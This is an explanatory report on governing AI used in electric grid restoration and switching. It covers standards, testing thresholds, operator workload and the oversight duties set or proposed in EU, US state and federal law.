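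NERC, the North American reliability organisation, has published an advisory white paper on AI in real-time grid operations. According to a post on the industry site Energy Central, almost all of NERC's mandatory security standards, known as CIP, date from before generative AI became important, and they contain nothing for or against it. They apply to the bulk electric system, roughly the wholesale grid, so much of a distributor's local switching may fall outside them. An assessor therefore can't take a utility's compliance with CIP as evidence that it controls its AI well.

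The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper in September 2024 on developing AI systems for nuclear applications. The paper is advisory and builds on existing safety engineering. The regulators want designers to consider how autonomous the AI is and what would happen if it failed, and to keep the whole system safe when the AI component behaves unexpectedly. Nuclear regulators are cautious and have more experience than most in rejecting failure rates that nobody can demonstrate, and their advice supports putting an interlock around the distributor's AI.

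EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, plans to develop a common risk file for each AI system, a set of assessment questions, and protocols for testing and monitoring, including safe fallback behaviour, through its *SAFERai* project. The questions will depend on the AI's autonomy, its access to other systems and whether it can write commands. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists more than 25 founding members, including NERC, Duke Energy and Pacific Gas & Electric.

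The project's most useful idea is to keep the vendor's evidence separate from the utility's. EPRI points out that a product can be suitable in principle but unsafe in the way a particular utility has deployed it. The vendor can supply test results for version 4 of a product, but only the utility can document its own permissions, procedures and training.

Version 1.0 is due between months 13 and 18 of the project, and EPRI aims to release the full open-source toolkit in 2028. A mid-size utility that takes part pays $25,000 a year for two years and contributes about 80 hours of expert time. The annual fee is around 4% of the distributor's $600,000 safeguards budget, which seems reasonable if the templates save an engineer a few weeks, though the distributor would still have nothing to certify this year.

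*AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, a paper Rana posted on SSRN in April 2026, presents a more detailed proposal. Its Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) is an overlay on CIP with 111 controls in 11 risk domains. Rana argues that no mandatory standard now governs model integrity, drift detection or the influence of AI output on operators. Anyone assessing the distributor would face these gaps.

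There is little evidence for the framework. A second paper, from May 2026, compares the framework's controls with CIP to identify what CIP leaves out, but comparing documents doesn't show that a utility with all 111 controls has fewer accidents or recovers faster. Rana offers pilot assessments but reports no results. The distributor can use the list to check for controls it has missed, without treating a full score as a pass.

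Two other guides are more general. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) takes utilities through a readiness assessment that starts from consequences. It cites cross-industry figures in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI, and attributes most failures to a poor fit between business needs and what the organisation can do. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the second edition of the British regulator's guidance, calls for clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight. Both can help a distributor plan, but Ofgem leaves the distributor to decide how much assurance is proportionate.

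### What the distributor can claim

The table matches the main claims about the restoration AI with the documents that support them.

| Claim | Most useful document | Status | What the distributor still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interlock blocks commands to locked switches | IEC 61508 | Certifiable | Switch labels are correct and regular tests take place |
| The AI can't weaken the interlock | TR 5469, later TS 22440 | Advisory; in draft | They share no map, power supply or login that could disable both |
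| Someone can take control in every operating state | TS 8200 | Voluntary specification | All 18 transfers work, with real staff |
| An intruder can't easily change the model or send commands | IEC 62443 and EN 304 223 | Certifiable in part; voluntary | The certificate covers the equipment as installed |
| Someone is responsible for the AI and reviews incidents | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable | That person has the time and authority to act |
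| Rollback finishes before harm occurs | No document sets the time | None | Timed drills against the shortest time to harm |
| The AI saves more customer-minutes than the rules | No safety or security standard covers this | None | A comparison on similar lines in the same months |

The strongest certificates support claims about the equipment around the AI, and the claims nearest to the AI's own behaviour have the weakest support.

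Assessors have good reason to go beyond published standards when they test a system that closes switches. The lack of a published test reflects how new the technology is more than how dangerous it is, and the distributor would still have to explain a burnt-out transformer to its customers. Vendors may object to tests that no standard requires, and that objection is fair for a low-consequence tool such as a crew-scheduling assistant, where extra tests waste everyone's time.

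### Numbers the distributor has to set

There are no accepted thresholds for how fast a rollback must be, how often staff should practise it, or how many plans an operator can review. The distributor can calculate its own thresholds and ask the assessor to challenge the assumptions behind them.

The simplest standard is for rollback time, which must be no longer than the shortest time to harm, minus a margin. The distributor's 15-minute procedure is therefore too slow for a hot transformer that lasts only 12 minutes. If staff can't speed up the procedure, the distributor can forbid the AI from adding load to a transformer that is already hot.

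For drill frequency, the nearest thing to a pass mark is the 15-month interval for testing incident plans in one American grid security standard. It wasn't chosen with AI fallbacks in mind. The formula for testing a relay offers a better starting point, because a fallback can also develop hidden faults, such as an outdated setting or an expired login. Suppose one appears every five years on average, and each drill finds it:

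share of the time the fallback is broken ≈ 0.2 × time between drills ÷ 2

The fallback is broken about 12% of the time when drills are 15 months apart and 5% of the time when they are six months apart. If a broken fallback is the only reason rollback fails, governed AI still beats the rules when the yearly chance of a serious event is up to about 3.4% with the longer interval, or 5.2% with the shorter one. The fault rate is a guess at first, but drill results will improve the estimate. If two of the first four drills find a broken fallback, the distributor should practise far more often.

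Alarm management provides a partial benchmark for operator workload. The American standard ISA-18.2 suggests that about six alarms an hour is very likely to be acceptable for one operator and that about 12 is the most that is manageable. The distributor's AI proposes six switching plans an hour on a normal day and 40 in a storm. But reviewing a plan takes three minutes, while many alarms take a few seconds. Even 12 plans an hour would occupy an operator for 36 minutes.

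The distributor could use its training simulator to set a limit on how many plans operators review an hour. Engineers would mix dangerous plans in with good ones and raise the rate from 10 plans an hour to 20, 30 and 40. If operators catch 19 of 20 dangerous plans at 10 an hour, 18 at 20 an hour and only 12 at 30 an hour, the limit should be no higher than 20 an hour, and perhaps lower at night.

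## What laws and regulators demand

Laws on infrastructure AI rarely set numerical limits like the distributor's 20 plan reviews an hour. They impose broader duties on operators, and these duties vary considerably. The main types appear in the European Union's AI Act, two versions of a Montana bill, California's SB 833 and an order from New York's utility regulator.

| Duty | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
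|---|---|---|
| Approve actions before they happen | SB 833 | Stopped in committee |
| Be able to intervene | EU AI Act | Law, but the duty starts in December 2027 |
| Be able to revert to human control | Montana's bill as introduced | Legislators removed it |
| Plan for risk | Montana's bill as passed | In force |
| Report use | New York's order | In force |

### When the AI Act counts infrastructure AI as high-risk

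Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system used in infrastructure is high-risk if its provider, usually the vendor, intends it to be a "safety component". *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists the services covered: digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or service efficiency doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU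 AI Act* points out that the failure condition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published two months before the Omnibus became law, are narrower on infrastructure. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they cover only AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and exclude functions that only inform or optimise and systems used only for cybersecurity.

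If the distributor operated in the EU, a neural network that decides whether a line is safe to energise would be high-risk because of its purpose, while a crew-scheduling assistant probably wouldn't be. The restoration AI is harder to classify. Its purpose is faster service, but a wrong command could electrocute a line worker. The vendor might argue that the interlock blocks such commands, so a failure of the AI alone wouldn't endanger anyone. But the definition doesn't specify whether to judge a failure with or without other safeguards, and a mislabelled switch could defeat the interlock anyway. The distributor should get the vendor's classification and reasons in writing, and plan for the AI being high-risk.

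Requiring an operator's approval wouldn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement is not a factor in classification, because the Act requires oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

A provider can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that meets one of two similar conditions. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document it and register the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the exemption narrowly. Under them, a system that makes a specific recommendation does more than prepare a decision, so an AI that proposes switching plans couldn't use the preparatory-task condition. An AI that only converts crews' reports into a standard format might be exempt.

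The distributor can also become a provider. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this can happen when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose or substantially modifies a high-risk system. A distributor that built its own switching agent on a commercial language model could therefore take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, technical access and information about known failures. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk, so the distributor should read the licence before building.

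### What the Act asks of vendors and operators

| Subject | Vendor's duty | Operator's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 26) | Build in automatic event logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support |
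| Robustness (Article 15) | Make the system resilient to errors and faults, possibly with backup or fail-safe plans | None under this article |
| Monitoring (Article 26) | Supply instructions | Follow them, watch the system, and suspend it and alert the vendor and authorities if it presents a risk |
| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Report to the authorities | Tell the vendor immediately, then the authorities |

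Six months of logs would let an assessor reconstruct a switching recommendation from three months ago. They may not help explain why the AI wrongly rated a transformer as healthy, because the error could take years to appear. The distributor should keep the records behind a rating for as long as it relies on that rating.

Article 14 comes closest to the distributor's need for an override. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on human oversight and penalties, stresses that the article requires the ability to override, not just a person's presence. The article's text, reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), says overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state. For the restoration AI, a stop halfway through a switching plan would have to leave the network safe.

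Article 14 also requires the vendor to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this duty falls on the vendor, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff. A vendor could put a warning in the manual without knowing that the distributor's operators approve 40 plans an hour. The deployer's separate duty to provide competent staff covers part of this gap, but it doesn't limit their workload.

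Article 15 says that technical redundancy may provide robustness, and that it may include backup or fail-safe plans. A second server running the same model could count as redundancy, but might repeat the first server's error, as FirstEnergy's backup did in 2003. The article doesn't require an operator to keep the old automation or a trained crew. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity partly fills this gap by requiring essential services to take business continuity measures, including backups and disaster recovery, though it doesn't specifically require them to practise working without an AI.

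Vendors normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether a 12-hour blackout counts as irreversible once every customer has power again, so the distributor's contract should require prompt reporting either way.

The duties may be especially hard to meet for AI agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the Act. They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

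### The new dates and a large exemption

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, has until 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies and national authorities time to catch up. A system that follows the official standards will be legally presumed to comply, but most of those standards were still in preparation in May 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates will not move if the standards are late again.

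Many systems may stay outside these rules for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this exemption to a type and model of system, rather than to each installation. If the vendor lawfully sells version 4 of the restoration AI to one utility in 2026, the distributor could buy the same version in 2029, and neither the vendor nor the distributor would have the new duties.

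This gives buyers another reason to refuse updates. Neither the exemption nor its explanation in the Omnibus defines a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining the model would count. The distributor's contract should specify who decides this and who pays if an update brings the system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a city-owned water company would need to find out whether it counts as a public authority.

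### Blame without control

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, objects that human oversight can make people accountable for decisions they can't really influence. Civil servants, she says, may be formally responsible for AI-assisted decisions without having the time or understanding to change them (Leiden University, *Human in the loop*, 2026).

Fink's examples come from public authorities such as tax offices, but the same problem can arise in a control room. An operator who has 90 seconds for a three-minute check may approve a dangerous plan, and the log will then show her name next to it. The company can say that a person made the decision, and the vendor can say that its override worked. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also warns against using a human to deflect accountability for an automated system.

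The AI Act makes the company responsible for organising oversight, and overloading an operator could breach its duty to give overseers the support they need. But the law sets no workload limit, so after an accident the operator might have to prove that her workload was unreasonable. The distributor can make this easier by recording the queue length and the time available with each approval. The operator could also use these records to show that managers had let the queue exceed their own limit.

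Fink still sees a role for human oversight, but wants organisations to define its purpose in advance and give people tasks they can do well. She thinks people are poor at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, but can give those affected by a decision a hearing. That is of little use for switching, because there is no time for a hearing while a transformer overheats. Her advice that having a human overseer is no excuse to reduce other safeguards is more useful to the distributor, because an interlock protects line crews even when the operator has no time to think.

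### What Montana removed

Montana's bill originally included duties close to those an infrastructure operator needs, but legislators replaced them. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) is the marked-up text showing the changes, and its *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is the final version.

| Subject | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Return to human control | The deployer can disable the AI's control and revert within a reasonable time | No duty |
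| Effects of a shutdown | The deployer considers disruption to infrastructure | No duty |
| Fallback | A plan to continue operating without the AI | No duty |
| Review and testing | Annual review of the risk policy, and testing | No duty |
| Risk policy | Must include the fallback | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework |

The Act no longer includes a duty to revert to human control or to test a fallback. A deployer now has to write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system, and the Act sets no deadline for it. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act names no inspector and sets no penalty for having no policy.

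The final version also covers fewer systems. It applies to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but it doesn't define "consequential decision". A utility could argue that legislators didn't mean to include decisions like closing a switch, even though closing one on a line where someone is working surely has consequences.

The rest of the Act protects the right to own and use computing technology. The state must show that any restriction on lawful use is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI and return to human control as a compelling interest, but the final version lists only having a risk policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so Montana could still try to require a tested fallback, though it might have to defend the rule in court.

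### California's prior-approval rule

SB 833 would have required a person to monitor a covered AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the AI carried it out. It would have applied only to state agencies that run or control access to critical infrastructure, not to private distributors. Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to administer the oversight, complete annual training and assess the agency's AI systems every year.

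The bill allowed periodic review where approval would be "substantially disruptive", and the agency's own oversight staff would have decided when that exception applied, without a numerical threshold. An agency in the distributor's position could have cited 40 plans an hour during a storm and stopped requiring approval, even for closing switches, because the bill didn't distinguish between more and less dangerous actions.

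The bill's first version declared an intention to ban AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. A later version would have required incident reports covering any AI failure that needed manual intervention to restore service, due within four hours if there was an ongoing urgent threat to public health or safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author agreed in July 2025 to remove the reporting requirement, partly because it might conflict with other bills. Over several years, the reports could have given distributors better evidence about how often AI causes serious events, which is the least certain number in the cost calculation.

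The Senate had passed the bill 37–0, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to the bill's legislative record. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill. The state agencies' cost estimates may have contributed to the committee's decision, but the record doesn't include a reason.

### Reporting in New York and Connecticut

New York's Public Service Commission took a less demanding approach on 17 September 2026, when it ordered utilities to report on their use of AI every six months, starting within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* says the commission wants to know how utilities use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. The utility National Grid said it would provide the requested inventory.

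The order is useful because its six-monthly reports give the regulator information it lacks, and the commission intends to use them to decide what further rules it needs. But the order doesn't require anyone to approve a plan or practise a takeover, and the reports may still miss model updates released in between.

In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar inquiry. They want details of each AI system, how much human oversight it has, and the protocols for using it. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the request also covers outside vendors, metering, and maintenance technology in power plants. The answers would reveal more about governability than a list of products would. But the request is only a petition, and utilities have no new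 reporting duty unless the regulator imposes one.

### A federal kill switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would affect utilities mainly through their suppliers. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and cut off users. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop. It would not cover the distributor, but it might cover a company whose model the distributor uses.

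Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary would not have to adopt either safeguard, so the final rules might contain neither.

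After a serious AI incident, the Secretary could order a company to shut its system down. It would have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable, but the bill doesn't guarantee them advance warning. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the shutdown would continue in the meantime. The bill gives the utility no appeal of its own, and its section on emergency orders doesn't repeat the instruction to consider infrastructure.

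Suppose the restoration AI ran on such a model and lost access to it halfway through a switching plan. The supplier's kill switch would have worked, but some customers might still have no power. A backup from the same supplier might help if the order affected only one version. If it affected the supplier's whole service, the distributor would need its own fallback.

### What an inspector could check

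*On the Complexities of Testing* describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and tests of whether oversight works, which take more time and depend on the setting. The same choice arises for most of the other duties.

| Duty | How an operator could meet it on paper | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Approve actions | Record a name beside every plan | Review times, and whether operators catch planted dangerous plans |
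| Be able to intervene | Show a stop button and a training certificate | What happens when staff stop the AI halfway through a plan |
| Be able to revert | Produce a takeover procedure | A timed transfer to the fallback, with the current shift |
| Plan for risk | Write a policy that cites a recognised framework | Little beyond the document, unless it contains measurable promises |
| Report use | File a list of known products | Whether the list matches software accounts, contracts and installed devices |
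| Keep logs | Store six months of files | Whether staff can reconstruct a chosen decision |
| Report incidents | File a report when someone notices | Whether outage records contain incidents that nobody reported |

Some records can expose a false claim without a live test. Review times, for example, can show that an operator approved plans faster than she could have checked them. Incident reports are harder to verify because an outage record may list a failed switch as the cause but omit the AI's command to move it.

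Even a testable duty may go untested. Vendors of infrastructure AI normally assess their own compliance with the AI Act before selling a system. The Omnibus's list of categories for outside assessors includes biometric systems but not the infrastructure systems discussed here. Authorities can investigate later, but by then the distributor may have relied on the AI for years.

The duty to revert would be among the easiest to inspect, because inspectors can time a drill and check that the service still works. Montana's original wording required reversion within "a reasonable amount of time", which would have left inspectors and utilities to argue about how long was acceptable. A better rule would require each operator to state how soon a failure of each function could cause harm, and to show that its fallback takes over before then. Inspectors could then apply the same test to every utility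 without imposing the same time limit on all of them.
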